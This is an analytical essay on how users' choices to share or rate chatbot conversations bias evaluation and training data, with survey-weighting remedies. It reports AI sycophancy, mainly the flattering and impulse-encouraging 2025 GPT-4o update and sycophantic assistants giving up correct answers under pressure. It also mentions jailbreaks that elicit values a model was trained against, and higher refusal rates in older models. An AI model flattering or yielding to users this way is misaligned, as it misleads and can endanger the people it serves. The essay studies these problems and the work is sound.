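true rate ÷ consented rate = 1 − m + m × k

GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 consented replies. If 10% of all replies were missing from the sample and such failures were five times as common among them, the true rate would be 1.4 times as high, or about 5.2 per 100,000. A forecast of 3.7 would still get a perfect score when checked against the consented replies. Failures would have to be about 15 times as common in the missing chats to cause an error as large as WildChat's average, a factor of 2.44. A difference that large seems unlikely for made-up facts, but less so for encouraging a delusion or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

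Comparing successive models is safer, since the factor cancels if m and k stay the same. But if OpenAI made a model much better at handling distressed users, k would change and the consented data would understate the improvement.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex. The model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Consumers' choices about whether to share their chats for training don't affect this result, but it may still be biased because OpenAI's employees aren't typical users.

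### The age of WildChat and the volunteering of its users

Sheahan and Carroll had two reasons to expect WildChat to perform badly. Its users had volunteered their chats, which might leave out sensitive subjects, and the conversations were two to three years old. Replacing recent production traffic with WildChat raised the average error factor from 1.75 to 2.44, but it changed both how the chats were collected and how old they were, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

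Some of the evidence suggests that the age of the WildChat data explains the bad results in the agent-related categories better than users' reluctance to share does. WildChat users were talking to much older models through a simple chat service, so their conversations offer few occasions for a model to lie about a tool. Even a few months can matter, since the change in conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 alone produced an error factor of up to 2.5 in the worst category.

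The team also sampled the two datasets differently. They chose production prefixes by picking random user messages, which gives long conversations more weight, but for WildChat they picked random conversations and regenerated the last reply. Some of the gap may come from this difference rather than from age or consent.

Separating the causes would require at least one more dataset. OpenAI could run the simulation on ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, if it still has them, under the same consent rule as its recent data. Any loss of accuracy would then come from the conversations' age. Alternatively, researchers could use chats that are about as recent as the production traffic but donated by volunteers.

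### The values Claude expresses

Studies of less clear-cut behavior, such as the values a model expresses, also average over contexts. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) defines an AI value as any normative consideration that appears to guide a response, such as "harm prevention" or "clarity". The study began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans during one week of February 2025. The paper lists no restriction to users who had allowed training, so the study may have avoided the consent problem in OpenAI's data. Its results still depend on what people were using Claude for that week.

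The researchers first removed conversations in which values were unlikely to matter. A small Claude model rated each one on a four-point scale from purely objective to purely subjective, and they kept the two most subjective levels. Under the model's instructions, a question about diabetes symptoms is mostly objective and is removed, while a request to design a workout routine is kept. This left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample.

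The study's percentages therefore describe only subjective conversations. In 3.0% of these, Claude strongly resisted the user's values, a category that includes refusals. If it never did so in the conversations the filter removed, the rate for the whole sample would be about 1.3%. The actual rate could be higher, because the filter may have removed some refusals to answer dangerous factual questions.

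Another Claude model then listed the values in each remaining conversation. For Claude, it counted values that the replies merely implied, but for users only those they stated outright. It found 3,307 different AI values, which the researchers grouped into 266 clusters, then 26, and finally five broad categories:

| Category | Share of all value expressions |
|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% |
| Epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning) | 22.2% |
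| Social | 21.4% |
| Protective | 13.9% |
| Personal | 11.1% |

The most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Three-quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. A few rare ones, such as "dominance" and "amorality", were contrary to Claude's training. *Values in the wild*, Anthropic's summary of the paper, says the most likely cause was jailbreaks, in which users trick Claude into ignoring its safeguards. These users have a reason to keep their chats out of training data, so a consented sample could miss such values entirely.

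Many values were closely tied to particular tasks. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in relationship advice, and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology. To measure these links, Huang and colleagues calculated an adjusted residual for each pair of value and task:

residual = (O − E) / √(E(1 − a)(1 − b))

O is the number of conversations with both the value and the task, and E is the number expected if the two were unrelated. The share of conversations with the value is a, and the share with the task is b. The researchers set the significance threshold at 4.33 because they tested thousands of values at once. "Historical accuracy" had a residual of 24.55 in conversations about controversial historical events.

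A large residual is strong evidence of a link, but it doesn't show how often the value appears. If a value appears in 1% of 300,000 conversations and a task in 2%, we would expect 60 conversations to have both by chance. If 200 do, the residual is about 18. With a tenth of the data and the same proportions, it falls to about 6. The expected number also depends on the other conversations in the sample, so a different mix of tasks would change the residual even if Claude's behavior on each task stayed the same.

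### Comparing models within one task

The values a model expresses differ so much by task that their ranking depends partly on what users ask for. Suppose Claude expresses technical excellence in 20% of coding chats and 1% of personal ones, and empathy in 1% of coding chats and 25% of personal ones. If people use it equally for both, empathy appears in 13% of chats and technical excellence in 10.5%. But if people share personal chats half as often as coding chats, technical excellence appears in 13.7% of the shared chats and empathy in 9%. A report based on the shared chats would describe the model as more technical and less caring than it is in actual use.

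One partial remedy is to compare rates within the same kind of task. Huang and colleagues did this for three groups of Claude conversations, and the results for strong resistance are striking:

| Conversations | Claude 3 Opus | Mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 9.5% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Creative writing | 7.9% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| Software development | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

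Overall, Opus resisted users at least three times as often as the other models, but less often in creative writing and software development. Its users also asked for different work, most often writing complete academic papers (17.2%), followed by creative writing (15.3%). Part of the overall difference may come from what people asked Opus to do, so the overall rate alone could make it look stricter than it is.

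Two tasks can't explain the whole gap. Given its rate in creative writing, Opus must have strongly resisted in nearly 10% of its other conversations, and it may really have been stricter in some of them. The Opus sample was also small (9,218 subjective conversations), so the zero for software could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus expresses values more strongly even within the same task. Their figures support this for enthusiastic agreement in creative writing (58.7% for Opus and about 40% or less for the others), but not for resistance in either task.

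Anthropic's next study, *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), made a more careful comparison. It sampled 309,815 subjective conversations in equal numbers from three models and 20 languages, and statistically controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. It then reduced hundreds of values to four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigor. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian.

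The differences between models were small. The largest was Opus 4.7's tendency toward caution, at about a quarter of a standard deviation from the average. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four scales account for only about 15% of the variation that remained after the controls. Using equal numbers of chats per language makes the comparison between languages fairer, but an unweighted average over the whole sample would not describe Claude's actual users, because it would give the twentieth most common language as much weight as the first.

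Comparing models within a task category doesn't correct for differences among the conversations in that category. "Creative writing" covers both bedtime stories and erotica, and users may choose different models for them or share them at different rates. Deployment simulation offers a better comparison because researchers can give several models the same conversation prefixes, so any difference in the next reply comes from the models and their settings. But if the models differ most in conversations that people keep private, the measured difference will still be the wrong size, and the ranking of the models may be wrong too.

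Like OpenAI, Anthropic tested its classification software on volunteered chats. Huang and colleagues had people review the software's results for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the results for Claude's values and 90% of those for how Claude had responded to the user's values. Anthropic also used feedback chats to check its sycophancy software. At the rates in that study, 80 random Claude conversations would include, on average, fewer than one person asking for relationship guidance. If people rarely submit feedback on such conversations, nobody will have checked whether the software grades them correctly.

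## How selection enters training

Developers also train new models on the conversations that users share. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. The company takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it to copy ideal replies, which people or existing models have written. It then uses reinforcement learning: the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated replies more likely. Shared conversations can enter this process in three ways:

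- As examples, when the model learns to copy the replies they contain.
- As prompts, when the developer keeps the user's messages and the model practices writing new replies to them.
- As preference labels, when users' ratings or choices teach the scoring system which replies are better.

### Shared chats as examples

Zhao and colleagues trained a model, WildLlama, to copy the replies in WildChat. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and the conversations collected up to July 2023. On MT-bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers out of 10, WildLlama scored 6.35. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 scored 6.26, and Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on ShareGPT conversations, scored 6.13. GPT-3.5, which wrote most of the replies in WildChat, scored 7.94.

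WildLlama was good at role-play and coding but weaker at extracting requested details from a text. The role-play result fits the dataset, since users asked for creative writing or similar assistance in 61.9% of a sample of English conversations. But only 6.7% were about coding, so a subject's share of the data doesn't reliably predict how well the model learns it. Llama 2 may already have been good enough at coding to need few examples.

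Selection can also add conversations that a developer doesn't want. At least one of two detectors flagged 6.6% of the chatbot's messages in WildChat as toxic, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the anonymous service attracted people who wanted such content. Training a model on the raw logs trains it to imitate those replies too.

No one appears to have published a comparison between a model trained on consented conversations and an otherwise identical model trained on the full set. The closest is the comparison between WildLlama and Vicuna. Zhao and colleagues trained WildLlama with Vicuna's code and settings, but people had chosen to share the conversations in both datasets. A developer could hardly run the full comparison without training on chats whose users had refused consent. Researchers could run a smaller version by asking people who donate their chat histories to mark the chats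 they would normally withhold, then training one model with those chats and another with the same number of ordinary ones. Until someone does this, we can only estimate the effect from how training works.

### Shared chats as prompts

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta turned conversations from Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger into training prompts for its chatbot characters:

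1. They filtered the conversations for privacy and safety.
2. They grouped similar prompts together and removed near-duplicates.
3. They adjusted the mix to match either the original traffic or a chosen target. At least 10% of the samples had to be first messages, for example, and no character could supply more than 3% of the conversations.
4. The model wrote new replies, a scoring system picked out the good ones, and the team trained the next version on those.

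The third step can correct an imbalance among the chats Meta still has, but it can't bring back a subject that the privacy filter removed. Meta also had outside contractors and its own content specialists talk to each new model, which is one way to fill a gap a developer knows about.

A shortage of one kind of prompt often does less harm in training than in a survey. A model can learn to answer emotional and ordinary messages differently, so the number of emotional examples matters more than their share. If selective sharing cuts emotional chats from 10% to 5.3% of the data, a million shared chats still contain 53,000 of them. Selective sharing does more harm when a subject is rare. If a subject makes up one chat in 100,000 and users share those chats a tenth as often as others, a million shared chats will contain about one example instead of ten.

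Missing prompts also matter little if the model already handles them well. Reinforcement learning works by comparing replies, so the model learns nothing from a prompt when every reply gets the same high score. Missing prompts matter little, too, if training on other subjects teaches the right behavior. A model that has learned to admit uncertainty about history may do so about medicine too.

The danger is greatest when the missing chats are rare, the model handles them badly, and the habits it learns from other chats make things worse. Conversations with people who have delusions probably meet all three conditions. Going along with an unlikely premise is helpful in a story and usually harmless in small talk, but it could be dangerous for someone who believes that strangers are following them.

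### Missing judges

A preference label depends on who gives it as well as on the conversation. Developers commonly train the scoring system, or reward model, on pairs of replies using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, as Nie and colleagues did. It converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

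If a fraction p of the judges prefer A, the formula fits best when the difference in scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that 45% of users prefer a blunt reply and 55% a gentle one, but those who prefer the gentle reply rate half as often. The blunt reply then gets 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.275), or about 62%, of the votes. The difference in scores should be −0.20, in favor of the gentle reply, but the reward model learns +0.49. Training will therefore make the model blunter, although most users prefer the gentle reply. The error is ln 2, or about 0.69, and collecting more ratings does not reduce it.

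Missing judges, the users whose preferences the data leaves out, are harder to compensate for than missing conversations. A model can usually tell from a prompt that a chat is about grief rather than code, so it can learn to treat the two differently. It often can't tell whether the user likes blunt answers, so it learns one style and uses it with everyone. This can make answers worse even on subjects with plenty of conversations. Missing judges do little harm when nearly everyone agrees, for instance that a program should run without errors.

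### Volunteered ratings

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot add a second, much stricter selection. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts typical feedback rates at 0.5% to 5% of interactions. Some users never press the buttons, and the rest press them for only some replies.

The best evidence about who rates responses is a fairly old survey of 526 ChatGPT users, conducted in May 2023 and reported in *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024). Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, though the association was weak. Of the 78 people who had given no feedback, about a third didn't know they could. Among the 152 people who had written comments, a social or ethical concern about the output was the least common of the listed motives. Recruitment deliberately targeted people who gave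 feedback, so the survey can't show what share of all users do. The results suggest that ratings overrepresent heavy users' preferences and that written comments are mostly about performance.

Which replies people rate may matter even more. Morandi and Viswanathan, of Cisco, describe a deployed system in which only 34% of ratings were positive, although they estimated that 83% of all replies were satisfactory. For selection alone to cause that gap, dissatisfied users would have to rate about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. The 83% came from a statistical correction, not from a check of the unrated replies.

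They also ran a simulation in which the true figure was known. They took 20,000 replies that GPT-4 had already graded, kept about half after sorting them by topic, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to respond to a bad reply as to a good one. The true share of good replies was 62.5%, but only 26.2% of the simulated ratings were positive. The simulation measures how much a given imbalance in response rates distorts the ratings, but it provides no evidence that real users behave this way.

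A general surplus of complaints may not harm training much. If dissatisfied users are always five times as likely to rate, every reply's odds of a thumbs-up fall by the same factor, and the better reply still ranks higher. The ranking can change when the factor differs between replies. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of copying. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a reply from a casual conversation, even if they liked it. A reward model trained on copying would therefore undervalue good conversation.

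Researchers can also look for reactions in what users write next, such as thanks or complaints. *WildFeedback* (2024) does this with WildChat, but its software detected only 48.4% of the cases in which human annotators saw dissatisfaction. This method also misses users who give up and leave without writing a reaction.

Rated chats can enter training even when the user has opted out. OpenAI says on its help page that if an opted-out user gives feedback on a conversation, it may use the entire conversation for training. Anthropic's consumer terms still included an exception for feedback in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions*, which reproduces the clause. Anthropic may also train on business customers' chats if someone submits feedback.

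Anthropic unlinks feedback on consumer chats from the user's ID before using it, and doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy but must also make it harder to tell whether a few enthusiastic users supply most of the ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

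The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this change, together with others involving memory and newer data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the problem, because such feedback can favor agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

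User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and compared thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. The results were good, but a test that rewards agreeable replies is unlikely to catch a model that has become too agreeable. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it.

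The ratings could have been misleading for two reasons. The people who pressed thumbs-up may have liked flattery more than everyone else did, which would be selection bias. Approval is also not the same as benefit, so the ratings might have favored flattery even if every user had rated every reply. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two.

### Approval when everyone rates

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) provide evidence that approval can be misleading even when ratings aren't volunteered. They used different instructions to create four assistants from GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and a baseline with no special instructions. They randomly assigned 200 people from Prolific to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day workweek, with one of the assistants. They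 asked every participant for ratings, so the results didn't depend on who chose to give them.

In a separate test, they asked each assistant factual questions and repeatedly challenged its answers:

| Assistant | Final accuracy under pressure | Respect rating, relative to objective | Satisfaction rating, relative to objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
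| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The ratings used five-point scales, so these differences are substantial. The most accurate assistant was the least popular, although the assistants' accuracy on a general knowledge test was almost identical when nobody challenged them. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly between assistants.

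Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their experiment doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers. Their instructions changed both the assistants' tone and how often they agreed, so participants may have disliked the way the objective assistant disagreed. The baseline was also about as popular as the strongly sycophantic assistant. If ChatGPT users behave the same way, ratings would discourage a developer from making an ordinary model more objective, but they wouldn't necessarily push the model toward ever more flattery, which is what seems to have happened with GPT-4o.

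Even a representative sample of users would not have been enough to make their ratings a safe target for training. Developers also need to measure whether the reply was true and whether it helped.

### Recruited judges

Developers can recruit people to judge replies instead of relying on volunteers, as in two public datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. Most of them went on to have conversations with language models, 8,011 in total across 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every reply on a sliding scale. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) created Meta's larger Community Alignment dataset, in which annotators from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four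 replies.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Pay per hour | £9 | $28 to $90 |

Recruitment fixes several problems with volunteered ratings. Recruited participants rate the replies they see, so the data include replies they found merely acceptable. Researchers know who the raters are and can balance them by age, gender and ethnicity, as both teams did for part of their data. They can also include people who rarely or never use chatbots and so have little or no occasion to press a thumbs button. About 10% of the PRISM participants weren't familiar with language models at all.

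PRISM also provides evidence that the choice of judges matters. Kirk and colleagues let random groups of 100 Americans or Britons pick the model they rated highest, then checked how well it suited other people. Groups drawn from only one part of the population tended to pick models that suited outsiders less well. In the US data, groups of 100 white participants appeared to pick better models for the whole population than representative groups did, but worse ones for non-white people, a harm that an average rating can hide. Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual and fluent but disagreed widely on whether it should reflect their own values, so the mix of judges probably matters most for subjective questions.

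The topic of conversation also affected the rankings. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in ones where participants could talk about anything. GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena when Kirk and colleagues applied the same method to both. The two groups of people talked about different things, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the judges from the effect of the conversations.

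Even a diverse group of judges can't express a preference for a reply they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, but their votes can't show this if all four options are secular. When models wrote four replies independently, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked for four replies with diverse values in a single request, the figure rose to 60%. They used this approach for Community Alignment. In tests with an AI judge in place of people, the approach also made it much easier to train a model toward any of four sets of values.

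Recruiting paid participants makes the conversations less realistic. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to hold two conversations about their values and two about something controversial, which produced far more talk of abortion and war than ordinary use would. They also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. People paid £9 an hour are unlikely to talk to a model as they would at 2 a.m. when they can't sleep, and they may behave differently if they know they are training an AI. Like data donation, recruitment also leaves some people out, in this case those who would never join a paid research site.

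Nie and colleagues combined the two approaches by having trained annotators judge replies to real conversations. These judgments were the main reward signal, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The team used predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples. This method keeps the real prompts and avoids relying mainly on volunteered ratings, but annotators who can tell that a reply about a divorce is kind and sensible still can't tell whether it helped the person who asked.

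## Reweighting the people who did share

Recruiting judges is expensive, and paid participants don't chat as they would at home. Most researchers therefore use the conversations that users shared and try to correct the imbalance afterward by weighting, or counting some chats more heavily than others. Pollsters have done this for decades, and their methods can be applied to chats fairly easily, but the information these methods require is hard to find.

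Suppose half of a chatbot's users are young and half are old, and everyone chats equally often. Coding makes up 40% of young users' chats and 10% of chats by old users, so the true rate across all chats is 25%. But young users share more of their chats and supply 800 of every 1,000 shared. Of those 1,000 chats, 320 from young users and 20 from old users are about coding, which gives a raw estimate of 34%.

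### Post-stratification and raking

Post-stratification requires each sharer's group and the size of each group in the target population. Every chat gets a weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the data

A young user's chat gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and an old user's gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The coding chats now add up to 320 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5 = 250 out of 1,000, which is the correct 25%. The method assumes that, within each age group, shared chats are as likely to be about coding as unshared ones.

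The correction costs precision, because each old user's chat now counts four times as much as a young user's and the result depends heavily on only 200 chats. Kish's effective sample size, which ignores any remaining bias, measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640, or 64% of the nominal size. If old users had supplied only 1% of the shared chats, each of their chats would have a weight of 50, and the effective size would be about 40. Pollsters often cap extreme weights for this reason. Pew Research Center (2026), for example, trims its weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which preserves precision but brings back a little of the imbalance.

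Post-stratification becomes difficult with many traits, because some combinations will contain few people or none, and researchers may not know how common each combination is. Raking requires only the total for each trait separately. It adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them fit. Suppose the users are also half men and half women, and the 1,000 shared chats come from young men (600), young women (200), old men (100) and old women (100):

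| Step | Young | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Before weighting | 80% | 70% |
| Adjust for age | 50% | 62.5% |
| Adjust for sex | 46.7% | 50% |
| Adjust for age again | 50% | 50.9% |
| Adjust for sex again | 49.8% | 50% |

Raking also assumes that the traits affect sharing independently. If women share half as readily as men at every age, raking works. If only young women are reluctant, the weighted totals for age and sex can both be correct while young women remain underrepresented. Researchers can reduce this problem by raking on combinations of traits, such as age and sex together, if they know the population total for each combination.

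### Modeling who shares, what they say, or both

Inverse-propensity weighting gives each shared chat a weight of 1 divided by the user's chance of sharing it. If young users share 8% of their chats and old users 2%, the weights are 12.5 and 50, the same four-to-one ratio as before. Researchers can't observe these chances, so they estimate them with a reference sample, a separate dataset that represents the target population and records the same traits. They pool it with the volunteers and fit a model that predicts which dataset each case came from. The weight is then the probability that a case came from the reference sample divided by the probability that it came from the volunteers.

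In the example, the reference sample could be 1,000 randomly chosen users whose ages are known but whose chats nobody has read. The pooled data would include 1,300 young cases, 500 from the reference sample and 800 from the shared chats, so the weight for young users is 500/800 = 0.625. For old users it is 500/200 = 2.5. With one trait, this gives the same weights as post-stratification but takes more steps. It is more useful with many traits, or with traits that don't divide neatly into groups, such as the number of days someone has used the service. However, the model of sharing has to be correct and the reference sample has to be representative.

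Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) models the answers instead. It uses each sharer's traits and answers, plus the size of every combination of traits in the population. A regression estimates the coding share for each combination, and researchers average the estimates, weighting each by its combination's share of the population. If the data include only three old women from rural areas, the regression estimates their group's coding share mostly from the patterns for old people, women and rural areas. MRP assumes that small groups follow the patterns of similar, larger ones. With two large age groups, the estimates are almost exactly 40% and 10%, so the average is again 25%.

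A doubly robust estimator combines a model of the answers with a model of sharing:

estimate = average prediction in the reference sample + weighted average of (actual − predicted) among the sharers

The estimate is correct if either the model of the answers or the model behind the weights is right. Suppose the model of the answers is poor and predicts a 34% chance of coding for everyone. Among the sharers, the actual figure is 6 points higher for the young and 24 points lower for the old. The correct weights count the two groups equally, so the correction is −9 points and the estimate is 25%. If instead the model of the answers is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero within each age group and the estimate is still 25%.

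In *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, Chen, Li and Wu (2018) developed an estimator of this kind for data from volunteers, using a random-sample survey as the reference. They tried it on volunteers surveyed by Pew and took the extra information from two large government surveys.

### Two conditions that every method shares

All five methods require ignorable selection, which means that among people with the same values of the weighting variables, sharing is unrelated to the quantity measured. They also require some sharers in every group. If no old users had shared a chat, there would be no chats from them to give more weight. A regression would still produce an estimate for old users, but only by extending the pattern found among the young. OpenAI's usage statistics exclude minors, so no weighting could make them describe teenagers.

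Now suppose selection isn't ignorable because users of all ages share coding chats twice as readily as other chats, while 80% of the shared chats still come from young users. Coding then makes up 0.4 × 2 / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6), or 57%, of young users' shared chats and 18% of old users'. The raw estimate of coding's share is 49% and the weighted estimate is 38%, but the true share is still 25%.

All five methods give 38% because they correct only for age. The doubly robust estimator offers no extra protection, since both of its models use only age. The weights are unchanged, so Kish's effective sample size is still 640. By Meng's definition, which counts the remaining bias, the weighted estimate is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 12 chats.

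Weighting roughly halved the error in that case, but it can also make an estimate worse. If users shared coding chats half as readily as other chats, the surplus of young people and the shortage of coding chats would partly cancel out. The raw estimate would be 21% and the weighted one 15%, because weighting would correct the surplus of young people but not the shortage of coding chats.

### Pew's tests of weighting

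Pollsters have measured how well weighting works by asking survey questions whose true answers are known. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, used three online surveys from 2016, each with more than 10,000 volunteers. They compared seven procedures built from raking, inverse-propensity weighting and matching, which keeps only the volunteers who most resemble the members of a representative sample. They did not test MRP. They ran each procedure with demographic variables alone and then with party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity added, and checked the results against 24 benchmarks from high-quality surveys.

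Before weighting, the average error was 8.4 percentage points. Demographic weighting reduced it to 7.6, and adding political variables reduced it by another 1.4 points on average. The best procedure still had an error of 6 points, so about 70% of the original bias remained. More elaborate methods never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. Raking on both demographic and political variables left an average error of 6.3 points whether the sample had 2,000 people or 8,000.

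The age-and-coding example shows why the choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. Any competent method makes the volunteers match the population on the variables it is given, but no method does much about other differences. Adding a variable helps if it is related to both who takes part and the question being asked. For questions about political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points before weighting. Weighting on demographics alone removed only 2.9 points, while weighting on demographics and political variables removed 11.7. Adding the political variables made little difference to the error on questions about family life and slightly increased it on questions about personal finance.

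*Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023) applied the same weighting scheme to six surveys of about 5,000 people each. Three used panels recruited by mail from random samples of addresses, and three used online volunteers. The average error over 28 benchmarks was 2.6 percentage points for the panels and 5.8 for the volunteers. It was about 11 points for volunteers aged 18 to 29 and for Hispanic volunteers. But the volunteer samples were more accurate on voter turnout, which all three panels overestimated by 8 or 9 points.

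Mercer and Lau attribute much of the volunteers' error to bogus respondents, who answer carelessly or falsely to collect rewards. Weighting can't correct a false answer, and it can give that answer more influence if the respondent also falsely claims to belong to an underrepresented group.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew study (Mercer, 2026), shows how such respondents can conceal a bias. Mercer surveyed 11,114 online volunteers shortly after the 2024 US presidential election. After weighting, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48%, which was exactly right for Harris and two points low for Trump. Mercer then removed the 18% of respondents who had fallen for at least one trap question, for example by claiming to have visited the International Space Station, and reweighted the rest. Harris now led by three points. She led by six when an automated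 screening service excluded nearly half of the sample.

Bogus respondents disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump, perhaps because they tended to pick the winner, and this offset a surplus of Harris voters among genuine respondents. A weighted estimate that matches a known total may therefore be right by accident. Scripts could affect weighted estimates from chat data in a similar way. The later release of WildChat contains many copied templates, and weighting it by country would count a script as a person from that country.

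In a set of slides, the polling firm Langer Research (2026) cites eight studies, including the vaccine study by Bradley and colleagues, as evidence that adjusting opt-in surveys does not consistently make them more accurate.

### Xbox polls and UK Biobank

*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, is the best-known success of reweighting. It analyzed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 Xbox users from the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and 65% of respondents were under 30, compared with 19% of voters. Before reweighting, the responses pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

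Wang and colleagues used MRP to correct the answers:

1. They divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which gave 176,256 combinations, or about one for every two respondents.
2. One regression estimated the chance that a person in each combination supported either major candidate, and another estimated the chance that such a supporter preferred Obama.
3. They weighted the combinations by their size among the 101,638 voters in the 2008 exit polls.

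On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's support was within 0.6 points of the result. The average error across the states and Washington, D.C., was 2.5 points.

The weighting variables probably explain much of this success. A person's party, ideology and previous vote are excellent predictors of their next vote, so among people who match on all three, owning an Xbox adds little to the prediction. Wang and colleagues asked for these details before each user's first poll, which reduced the risk that people would adjust their stated party to fit their new choice. No comparable variable is available for predicting whether someone will ask a chatbot about a divorce. Age and education would help a little, but they resemble Pew's demographic weights more than a previous vote.

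UK Biobank, a large medical research database, is a better match for donated chats because its volunteers contributed detailed personal data. Only 5.5% of the 9.2 million people invited took part. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) used inverse-propensity weights to correct for selection bias. Their reference sample was 687,491 census records of people who would have been eligible. Their model started with ten traits, including education, health, home ownership and the number of cars in the household, and allowed for interactions between them.

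Before weighting, 4.4% of the volunteers reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the census sample. Weighting raised the volunteers' figure to 8.5%. It also corrected relationships between variables, some of which had been reversed. In the unweighted data, older volunteers were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, while in the census sample older people were more likely to. On average, weighting removed 87% of the bias in relationships between yes-or-no variables, but it reduced the effective sample size to about 32% of the original.

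The 87% figure overstates how well weighting works, because the tests used the same variables as the weights. When van Alten and colleagues left the two variables in each test out of the model, weighting still removed about 69% of the bias. That figure is a better guide for traits the census doesn't cover, but only for those that resemble the variables left in the model. The researchers couldn't check the results for less closely related traits, such as personality.

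UK Biobank's correction was far more successful than Pew's, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Pew measured errors in estimated percentages, while most of the UK Biobank tests concerned relationships between variables. The Biobank weights also included self-reported health, which is closely related to both volunteering and the subject of the research. A chat study would need a similar variable, such as how much people confide in chatbots or how strongly they object to sharing.

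### The traits missing from chat logs

Public chat logs rarely record a user's age, education or reason for using the chatbot. WildChat's network addresses show at most a rough location. Software can sort the chats by subject, but weighting by subject would require knowing how common each subject is among all chats, which is usually what researchers are trying to find out.

A developer has more information to use, since it knows each account's plan, country and amount of use. It could compare people who opted out of training with those who didn't, and give more weight to sharers who resemble those who opted out. This would correct for heavy users opting out more often, for instance, but not for people opting out because of what they were going to write.

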